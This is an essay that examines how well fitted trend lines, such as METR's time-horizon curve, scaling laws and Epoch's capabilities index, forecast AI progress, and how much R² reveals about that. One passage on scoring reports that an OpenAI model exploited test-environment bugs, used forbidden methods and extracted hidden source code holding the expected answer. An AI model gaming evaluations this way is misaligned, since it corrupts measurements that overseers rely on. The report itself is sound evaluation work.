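Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes about three seconds. The longest take up to 30 hours. METR hired skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Their attempts took 2,529 hours in total. For 21 tasks without such timings, researchers estimated the length.

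Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and h and β are constants estimated separately for each system. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The constant β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

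Suppose a system has a horizon of one hour and β = 0.6. The curve gives it a 77% chance on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour task. It has an 80% chance on a task of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so β = 0.6 is realistic.

This logistic curve describes one system's success across tasks of different lengths. It has no bearing on whether horizons follow a logistic curve over time, which METR and its critics later disagreed about.

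A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

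### Converting the R² into scatter

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the log horizons of 12 frontier systems against their release dates. The systems run from OpenAI's GPT-2 (February 2019), with a horizon of 2 seconds, to its o3 (April 2025), with a horizon of 110 minutes. The slope implies that the horizon doubles every 207 days. They repeated the analysis on 10,000 random resamples of the tasks and runs, which gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. The line's R² is at least 0.96, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites 0.98.

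The formula given earlier for recovering scatter from R² assumes evenly spaced dates, but Ge and colleagues list the actual release dates. Those of the 12 systems up to o3 have a standard deviation of 695 days, which is 3.36 doublings at 207 days each. The residual scatter in doublings is therefore

$$\sigma = 3.36\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2}}$$

An R² of 0.98 corresponds to a scatter of 0.48 doublings, or a factor of 1.4, which means systems typically arrived about 100 days ahead of or behind the line. An R² of 0.96 corresponds to 0.69 doublings, a factor of 1.6, or about 140 days. That is a close fit for a quantity that rose about 3,300-fold, but the factor of 1.4 describes the line's usefulness much better than the R² of 0.98 does.

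Much of the R² comes from three old systems, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which account for 72% of the squared variation in the dates. The dates of the nine systems from GPT-4 onwards have a standard deviation of only 228 days, or 1.1 doublings. For these nine alone, the same scatter of a factor of 1.4 would give an R² of about 0.84. Someone forecasting the next year of AI progress would probably care most about these nine.

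The R² is also calculated as if each horizon were measured exactly, although each one is an estimate with a wide margin of error. Kwa and colleagues argue that these errors affect the slope less than one might expect. Tasks that take humans equally long can vary widely in difficulty for AI systems, so a batch of unusually easy tasks would raise every system's horizon together, moving the line up without making it steeper. They are therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any single horizon.

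### METR's case for an exponential

METR compared the exponential with linear growth, in which the horizon gains the same number of minutes each year, and with hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, as the 1960 population formula does. The exponential fitted much better than either.

Linear growth was never a plausible alternative to exponential growth. If the time horizon had grown linearly from GPT-2 to o3, it would have been about 73 minutes when GPT-4 was released, but GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. The comparison with hyperbolic growth is more informative, because some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research.

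The most important alternative for long forecasts is a logistic curve. METR says on its results page that a logistic fits poorly because it has seen no evidence of slowing growth. It adds that the left side of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". An appendix to the 2025 paper includes a similar caveat.

METR's point about asymptotes is stronger than its claim of a poor fit, because a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits such data as well as an exponential does. For the same reason, the fit was not evidence against a ceiling some way above the level of the latest systems.

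Kwa and colleagues ran several other checks. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. Changing the task weights or the fitting method made little difference. They also scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones.

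Kwa and colleagues estimated the trend from 2023 to 2025 without the shortest tasks and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. This is better evidence than an R² because the two estimates rely on partly different data, but this comparison still tests only whether past growth was steady.

The same paper contained signs that growth was no longer steady. o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). The systems released in 2024 had a doubling time of 143 days when analysed alone. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks, the doubling time was around 70 days, although Kwa and colleagues suspected that the time estimates for its easier tasks were too low. They wrote in the abstract that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024". The fit to the full series still had an R² of 0.96 or more.

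### Rival curves for the same data

Moss (2026) fitted four curve shapes in a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data. They scored about equally well but gave different dates for when AI systems would reach much longer tasks. Even if growth stays exponential, uncertainty about the rate alone makes the dates diverge quickly. Kwa and colleagues projected that AI systems would reach a horizon of one work month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, a doubling time of 207 days gives a date of December 2028, while the 143-day doubling time of the 2024 systems gives November 2027.

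Ge and colleagues went further and argued that growth might be about to level off. In February 2026 they fitted a logistic (sigmoid) curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier systems, the latest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their analysis. METR had reported an inflection point far in the future for its own sigmoid, and had treated this as a reason to expect no plateau soon.

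The new curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so it appeared to fit far better. Ge and colleagues caution, however, that the two fits are not directly comparable.

They fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared errors in minutes, while METR's line minimises squared errors in logarithms. Scoring both in minutes therefore puts METR's line at a disadvantage. It also means the early systems have almost no effect on the score. If a curve puts GPT-2 at one minute instead of two seconds, it is 30 times too high, but the squared error is less than one. If the curve is 14% off for GPT-5's 137 minutes, the squared error is about 370, roughly 400 times as large.

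The square root of 27 is about 5, so the sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes. That is small for GPT-5 but larger than GPT-4's entire horizon, so a curve can have this score and still be badly wrong, in relative terms, about most of the growth since 2019.

The fitting method has a large effect on the results in this comparison. Ge and colleagues also tested a more elaborate model made of exponentials, which they fitted to the successes and failures on individual tasks. Its mean squared error in minutes was 2,875, over eight times that of METR's exponential. Ranking the models by this measure therefore does not rank their curve shapes.

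Even a fair comparison would favour the sigmoid a little, because it has an extra constant and includes the exponential as a limiting case. Ge and colleagues did not penalise extra constants or hold back data to test whether the sigmoid's error was smaller by enough to justify the extra constant. They explain that the dataset was small and that they wanted to estimate the inflection point rather than forecast accurately.

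### Reasoning as a second technology

Ge and colleagues also gave a reason why growth might level off. They divide an AI system's capability into a base part, which comes from model size and data, and a reasoning part, which comes from training the system to work through a problem step by step. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first major system of the second kind. In their model, the horizon is proportional to

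$$b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma\, r(d)\bigr)$$

where d is the release date, b and r are sigmoids for the base and reasoning parts, and γ measures how much reasoning adds. For systems without reasoning, r is zero. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for the base part and June 2026 for reasoning.

Under this model, growth looked exponential because reasoning became the main source of growth as the base part slowed. After June 2026, both parts would be past their inflection points. Each would then less than double, so the horizon would grow less than fourfold unless a new technology arrived.

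They also proved that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially before the first inflection point, more slowly between the first and the last, and then levels off. The percentage growth rate of a single sigmoid falls from the start, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of its parts' growth rates. If each technology follows a sigmoid, the percentage growth rate of a fixed set of technologies can therefore only fall. If the measured rate rises, either at least one new technology has joined the product or the model is wrong.

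This argument is more useful than the low squared error. It identifies further breakthroughs as what would keep the exponential going, and leaves open whether they will come. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

### Longer tasks and new task suites

Testing either curve requires accurate measurements of later systems, which became harder to make as AI improved. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks that mattered most for the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. If a system can do most of the longest tasks, it has a long horizon, but the tasks are too short to measure that horizon accurately.

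METR responded by enlarging the suite to 228 tasks, a version it calls Time Horizon 1.1, but this helped only briefly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the enlarged suite had just 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

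Scoring also became harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It also found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it scored the runs with cheating, so a scoring rule can move a single point on the chart a long way.

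The human completion times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no successful timings. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

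An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time, because it leaves the slope unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by using more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler mentions but that could not be tested with the public data.

The choice of people to time also affects what a horizon means for real work. When Kwa and colleagues timed some of METR's own coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's horizons are closer to contractor time, so a system with an eight-hour horizon may only be able to do tasks that an experienced maintainer finishes in an hour or two.

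### What equal multiples mean

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is as tall as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that the two steps are not equally hard for AI systems.

METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI systems rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve f, fitted to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In the simpler of their two models, the logarithm of the odds that a system succeeds is

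$$\alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where α is the system's ability and β is the same for all systems. The curve f converts human time into difficulty. It is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is therefore not much harder for an AI system than a 2-minute one.

The horizon is the length at which this expression equals zero. Where f is flat, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. If f were a quarter as steep between 2 and 30 minutes as elsewhere, the same gain in ability would produce four times as many doublings of the horizon in that range, and steady progress in ability would look like a burst of growth.

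In cross-validation, their models predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they point out that neither their method nor METR's uses release dates to estimate horizons. The straight line on the chart is therefore a real pattern in the measurements. But horizons are measured in human time, and the data do not show that a constant doubling time means constant progress in ability. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends this objection to every measure of AI capability, on the grounds that none has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

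This problem is less serious for a forecast of the horizon itself, because the forecaster only needs to predict the number METR will measure, whatever that number means.

### How the forecasts did in 2026

The simplest forecast starts from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and extends it 295 days, to the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon would double 1.43 times and reach 4.9 hours. Cotra reports that METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

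Other doubling-time estimates available before the result included those in the 2025 paper and one by ryan_greenblatt (2025), who put the doubling time for 2025 at around 135 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

| Doubling time | Basis | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days | Slow end of the 2025 paper's interval | 4.3 hours |
| 207 days | The 2025 paper's line | 4.9 hours |
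| 166 days | Fast end of the 2025 paper's interval | 6.3 hours |
| 143 days | 2024 systems alone, in the 2025 paper | 7.7 hours |
| 135 days | ryan_greenblatt's estimate for 2025 | 8.3 hours |

All five are too low. The paper's line is too low by a factor of 2.4, and even the fast end of its interval is too low by a factor of 1.9. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but it assumes a single growth rate for the whole period.

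This single result was too noisy to settle the matter. A horizon of 12 hours implies a doubling time of 109 days since o3, but the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours implies 193 to 57 days, and the slow end is compatible with the original estimate. METR had also changed its task suite, and its figure for o3 had changed too. By August 2025 that figure was 1 hour 32 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. From that starting point, the forecast based on a 207-day doubling time falls to 4.1 hours.

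Later evidence also points to faster growth. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 110 days and, citing The Information, that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about one human work week.

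Extending o3's horizon at 207 days per doubling gives 13 hours by the date of the November post, about a third of the reported figure if a work week is 40 hours. The 143-day rate gives 31 hours and the 135-day rate gives 37. These faster rates came from much shorter stretches of data. The frontier systems of 2024, for example, came out within seven months of each other, and a range that short raises R² far less than a range of six years. An analyst who chose among the three rates by R² would probably have picked the 207-day rate, which came from the full series, and made the worst forecast.

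The November measurements come from a new suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one exercise, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The fast doubling time therefore applies only to the tasks in the suite that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reached a similar conclusion from other measures. It found acceleration on three of them, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easier to train AI systems by trial and error.

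### The sigmoid's ceiling

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so we can estimate the ceiling of the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. Their inflection point, 6 June 2025, falls between the releases of o3 and xAI's Grok 4. According to tdo, METR's horizons for these two systems were 92 and 110 minutes. The curve's typical error was 5 minutes, so its value in June was probably around 100 minutes. That puts the ceiling at around 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

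Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the ceiling. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists its horizon as about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR had published a first figure for it in December 2025, but it was not among the 15 systems in the fit. The interval extends below the ceiling, so this result alone was not decisive. METR then added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. Its 12-hour horizon is 3.6 times the ceiling, and the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is 1.6 times the ceiling. Dividing the 12 hours by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 gives 5.2 hours, which is still above the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is about 12 times the ceiling.

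The sigmoid therefore failed badly as a forecast. Its typical in-sample error was only 5 minutes, but its forecast for Opus 4.6 was off by more than eight hours. The two-part model with a separate sigmoid for reasoning is harder to score, because its inflection point was only in June 2026 and a new technology could always extend it.

METR's fitted line did not clearly do much better than the sigmoid in February. The 4.9-hour forecast starts from o3, which was well above the line. If o3 was twice the line's value, for example, the line would have given only 2.5 hours for Opus 4.6, which is below the sigmoid's ceiling, and the two curves would have been about equally wrong. They separated over the following months because METR's line kept rising. By November the same line would have given 6.5 hours, about a sixth of GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon, while the sigmoid could give no more than a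 twelfth.

By the end of 2026, the curve with a twelfth of the squared error had given the worse forecast, though neither curve was accurate. Horizons kept growing exponentially or faster, as METR expected, but its estimated growth rate was much too low. Ge and colleagues were wrong about the inflection point. They were right that METR's forecast was fragile, but they expected it to be too high, and it was too low.

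### A change in rate that R² did not reveal

An R² of 0.98 does not rule out a large change in the growth rate. Suppose a horizon doubles every 207 days for the first half of a period and every 110 days for the second half, with no noise. By the formula for piecewise trends, a single straight line fitted to the whole period has an R² of 0.977, which would give a reader no reason to suspect that the growth rate had almost doubled.

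R² is a poor test of whether a trend has changed. The news site Aigazine took an R² of 0.93 on METR's newer trend line as a sign that the acceleration was not noise, but that R² measures how much better the new line fits than a flat one. Testing for acceleration means comparing the new line with the old one, for instance by checking whether later systems keep landing above the old line. The p-value of 0.006 for o3 was an early result of this kind, and the 2026 measurements added more.

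People who knew about the possible acceleration still found it hard to adjust for. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. The result for Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks, and in March Cotra guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in November was a work week, which is at the top of the January range and well below the March guess, though the new suite makes the comparison rough.

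The forecast date for month-long tasks has also moved earlier. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours and horizons keep doubling every 110 days, they will reach 167 hours, a month of work, around July 2027. That is about a year before the earliest date Kwa and colleagues projected.

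## Fit statistics in other claims about AI progress

METR's time-horizon trend line has a published R², but many other claims about AI progress rely on trend lines with no fit statistic. Readers judge these by eye, or by how much the quantity has grown. When the underlying data are public, anyone can calculate the R² and compare the line with later results.

### Training compute after 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, compared with about sevenfold at the pace of Moore's law. The chart had 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet to the board-game systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. OpenAI chose relatively well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it. It aimed for estimates accurate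 to within a factor of two or three.

The post gives no R², but its worked examples and the 300,000-fold figure give compute estimates for twelve of the systems. A line fitted to these twelve by publication date has a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to OpenAI's. Its R² is only about 0.76, and the residual scatter is a factor of ten. DQN, a 2013 system that played Atari games, used about a two-hundredth of the compute of AlexNet, which came out a year earlier. AlphaGo Zero used ten times as much compute as the line predicts.

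OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long this one would last, and that it would be a mistake to be confident of an end "in the short term". It also published the numbers needed to estimate a limit. The largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. If computing power kept doubling every 3.4 months, the hardware cost of the largest run would rise from $5 million to a trillion dollars in five years at constant prices, or in six if the same money bought 50% more computing power each year. The trend therefore had to slow by about 2024, and this estimate does not use a fit statistic.

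The growth in compute slowed much sooner. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added later systems to the chart and found that the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. A run would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-3 to stay on the trend line.

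A later model gives a longer test. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, puts the training run for xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's unit, the petaflop/s-day, is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so Grok 4 took about 5.8 million of them. AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700 in October 2017. Grok 4 came out 93 months later, in July 2025, which is 27.3 doublings at the 3.4-month rate:

$$1{,}700 \times 2^{27.3} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{11}$$

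The forecast is about 48,000 times too high, an error of 15.5 doublings. The line fitted to the twelve systems is well below AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and a forecast that starts from that line is about 10,000 times too high.

The trend before 2012 would have failed just as badly in the other direction. In an addendum, OpenAI estimated that training compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. If that trend had continued for the roughly five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, after holding for half a century, compute would have grown sevenfold. It grew 300,000-fold, so the forecast would have been about 43,000 times too low.

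Training compute is still growing exponentially, but more slowly than a doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of five to six months for 2010 to 2024. Over ten years, the difference between doubling every 3.4 months and every 5.2 months amounts to a factor of about 4,700.

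### The densing law

Other trend lines track how small a model can be for a given level of performance. In *Densing law of LLMs*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) define a language model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) that a reference model would need to get the same scores. The researchers found that the highest density among openly available models doubled about every 3.5 months.

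That rate gives 116-fold growth in two years. Over a range that large, with evenly spaced dates, an R² of 0.90 corresponds to residual scatter of a factor of 1.6. The line also follows the highest density to date, and leaving out weaker releases raises R², as it does on any chart of records.

O'Neill and colleagues report a similar trend: the size of the smallest model able to solve a difficult technical challenge halves every three months. Over two years, that is a 256-fold reduction, 2.2 times the reduction from halving every 3.5 months. The rough agreement makes it more plausible that small models improved quickly, but it doesn't test either rate as a forecast. Such a test would require fixing the line on some date and measuring the density of models released afterwards.

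Capability density also depends on a second fitted curve, which relates the reference models' performance to their size. The researchers use this curve to estimate how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model, and they may need to extend it to sizes nobody trained. An error in the curve changes the density of every model calculated from it.

### Scaling laws

Curves of this kind are called scaling laws. They relate a model's error to its size, its training data or its computing power, usually with logarithms on both axes. A common form is

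$$e(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha}$$

where N is the model's size, A and α are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large the model became. If E is zero, the curve is a straight line on these axes. If not, it gradually flattens, much as a logistic curve does near its ceiling.

Suppose the true curve is e = 2% + 40% × N^(−0.3), where N is model size relative to the smallest model. A researcher trains models with N = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and fits a straight line to the logarithms.

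| Relative size | True error | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% | 40.9% |
| 10 | 22.0% | 22.6% |
| 100 | 12.0% | 12.4% |
| 1,000 | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6% | 1.1% |

The line has an R² of 0.998 and is within 4% of the true value at every size the researcher trained. At a million times the smallest size, it predicts an error less than half the true one and well below 2%, which no model of this kind can beat.

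Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by their error on larger scales than those used for fitting, instead of by the constants that fit best. They released a benchmark of 90 tasks for such comparisons. This test is a hindcast that holds out larger scales instead of later dates. It is much easier to run for scaling laws than for trends over time, because a laboratory can hold back its largest models or train a new one, while new data on a time trend require waiting.

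Performance on practical tasks is harder to predict. A language model's training error, which measures how well it predicts text, often falls smoothly with scale, but scores on downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions, may not change as smoothly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the pattern. A close fit for one task and setup is therefore weak evidence about another. If researchers mostly publish the curves that fit, published scaling laws will also make scaling look more reliable than it is.

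### Milestones in human history

Some forecasts place AI at the end of a much longer series. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, compiled 128 milestones from sources that included a Nobel laureate, the astronomer Carl Sagan and ChatGPT, and grouped them into 14 clusters. The first cluster is the domestication of fire, 700,000 years ago, and the last is AI, dated to 2023. Modis concluded that the complexity of human society is at its peak and will soon decline, and that the next milestone of similar importance will come around 2050.

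Modis converts the dates into complexity values by assuming that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and that all 14 milestones are equally important. The complexity each one adds is then inversely proportional to the gap that follows. In the paper's units it is roughly one divided by the gap in years, so the 28 years from the Internet (1995) to AI give the Internet a value of about 0.036. AI has no value yet because nobody knows when the next milestone will come, which leaves 13 points.

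Modis fitted a bell-shaped curve, the derivative of a logistic, to these points and reported an R² of 0.985. The R² is calculated on the ordinary scale, where the early values are almost zero, so the latest few points largely determine it. Modis notes that the forecasts depend heavily on the six most recent milestones. The curve has three constants, so it is likely to fit six points well.

Changing a single date can move the peak. If AI were dated from 2012, the year of AlexNet, the Internet's value would be 1/17, or 0.059, well above the fitted curve's maximum of about 0.038. If a milestone of equal importance arrives in 2030, AI's value will be 1/7, or 0.14, four times what the curve predicts.

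The method has also been tested by one real forecast. In earlier work, Modis predicted that the next milestone after the Internet would come around 2033, with AI as a candidate. By Modis's dating, AI arrived ten years early, 28 years after the Internet instead of 38. Modis regards the new results as largely compatible with the old ones because the new curve has about the same width and still peaks near the present. But change came faster than forecast, while the theory predicts that it is about to slow.

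The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew the opposite conclusion from similar lists. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how long ago each event happened against the time to the next event, with logarithms on both axes, and took the roughly straight line as evidence of accelerating progress. The forecast depends heavily on whether the curve bends. With Modis's constants, each milestone before the bend adds about 2.2 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap is shorter by the same factor. If that pattern continued after the 28-year gap before AI, the next gaps would be 13, 6 and 3 years, and the number of milestones would grow without limit around 2046. The bell curve instead gives gaps of 29, 40 and 71 years.

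Both readings assume that the lists record events evenly across history. Suppose instead that people remember recent events better, so that each event on a list happened half as long ago as the one before. Fourteen such events would run from 700,000 years ago to 85 years ago. The gap after each event would be half that event's age, so the points would form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, with an R² of one, even if equally important events had occurred at a constant rate. Scattering the dates at random, with the same average density on the log axis, still gives an R² of about 0.86, partly because the gap between an event and the next one on the list can never be longer than the event's age.

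Modis raised this objection too, writing in 2012 that fading memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". Modis replies that the most important events survive in memory, and that few since the Renaissance could have been forgotten. That is reasonable for the printing press, but less so for choosing among recent inventions, because nobody can yet know which will have lasting importance. A list compiled in 1900 would be a useful check. If its milestones also became more frequent towards 1900, fading memory would be the more likely explanation.

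### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Claims that AI progress has sped up rest on a piecewise trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI reports that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index behaves roughly like a logarithm, so Epoch AI fits the lines to the scores rather than to their logarithms.

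The published scores make it possible to calculate R² for several lines.

| Record-setting models | Points per year | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All, March 2023 to June 2026 (18 models) | 13.6 | 0.94 |
| Reasoning only (13 models) | 14.2 | 0.98 |
| Non-reasoning only (10 models) | 6.4 | 0.79 |
| Non-reasoning, without GPT-4 (9 models) | 10.8 | 0.99 |

A single line through all 18 records has an R² of 0.94, which does not suggest a break. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that leaving out GPT-4, the oldest model in the group, raises the rate for non-reasoning models from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year and cuts the speed-up from a factor of 2.2 to 1.3. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. Moving it from the bottom of that interval to the top lowers the non-reasoning rate from 8.8 to 4.7 points a year.

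There is good reason to keep GPT-4 in the fit, because the slow period was real. GPT-4 set the record in March 2023, and no model beat it on this index for almost a year. But the slow period ended before reasoning models arrived. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that a piecewise fit puts the break around February or March 2024, months before OpenAI's o1-preview, and that several models without reasoning are on the faster trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which used older data, put the break in April 2024, with rates of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

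The jump when reasoning models appeared is more robust than the change in slope. In September 2024 the reasoning line is about 5 points above the non-reasoning line, whether or not GPT-4 is included. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump raises the level once, while a faster rate keeps adding to it.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the acceleration with hindcasts of eight curve shapes. Before comparing the curves, its researchers chose forecast error up to six months ahead as their main measure. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast best on three of four indices. Several other accelerating curves did about as well, so the researchers could not settle on a precise growth rate.

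This is much stronger evidence than R², though it still relies partly on hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to treat reasoning models separately. The fourth index, from WeirdML, adds a different kind of support. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and progress on it followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that AI companies had not focused their new training methods on tasks this constrained. A single line is roughly what one would expect if those methods caused the acceleration elsewhere. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break.

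### METR's estimate for Anthropic

A second claim of acceleration concerns only Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

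That interval describes one version of the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR's own range of plausible values was wider than the statistical interval at both ends, and it said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

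Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Twelve Anthropic models set a company record between February 2024 and June 2026. Their scores rose by about 13 points a year until September 2025 and by about 19 points a year after that, a ratio of 1.4. Leaving out the last model, Claude Fable 5, lowers the ratio to 1.2. A single line through all twelve scores still has an R² of 0.98.

The scores may also reflect a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models' scores alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the growth rate, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit the data well.

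METR's faster line rises by 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Growth at 1.63 times that rate would be 25 points a year, and a jump of about 4 points would make up the difference in the first year. The two descriptions would then give the same total gain so far and differ by only 4 points after another year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is more than 6 points wide, so the next few models may not show which description is right.

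METR's case for a break in the trend includes evidence beyond the fitted line. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. A fit to benchmark scores could not have ruled out that explanation. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

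Outsiders can check little of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can reasonably give weight to METR's judgement, since its staff saw the data and METR took no payment from Anthropic. But readers are relying on that judgement, because the public evidence is mostly a fit to a noisy index.

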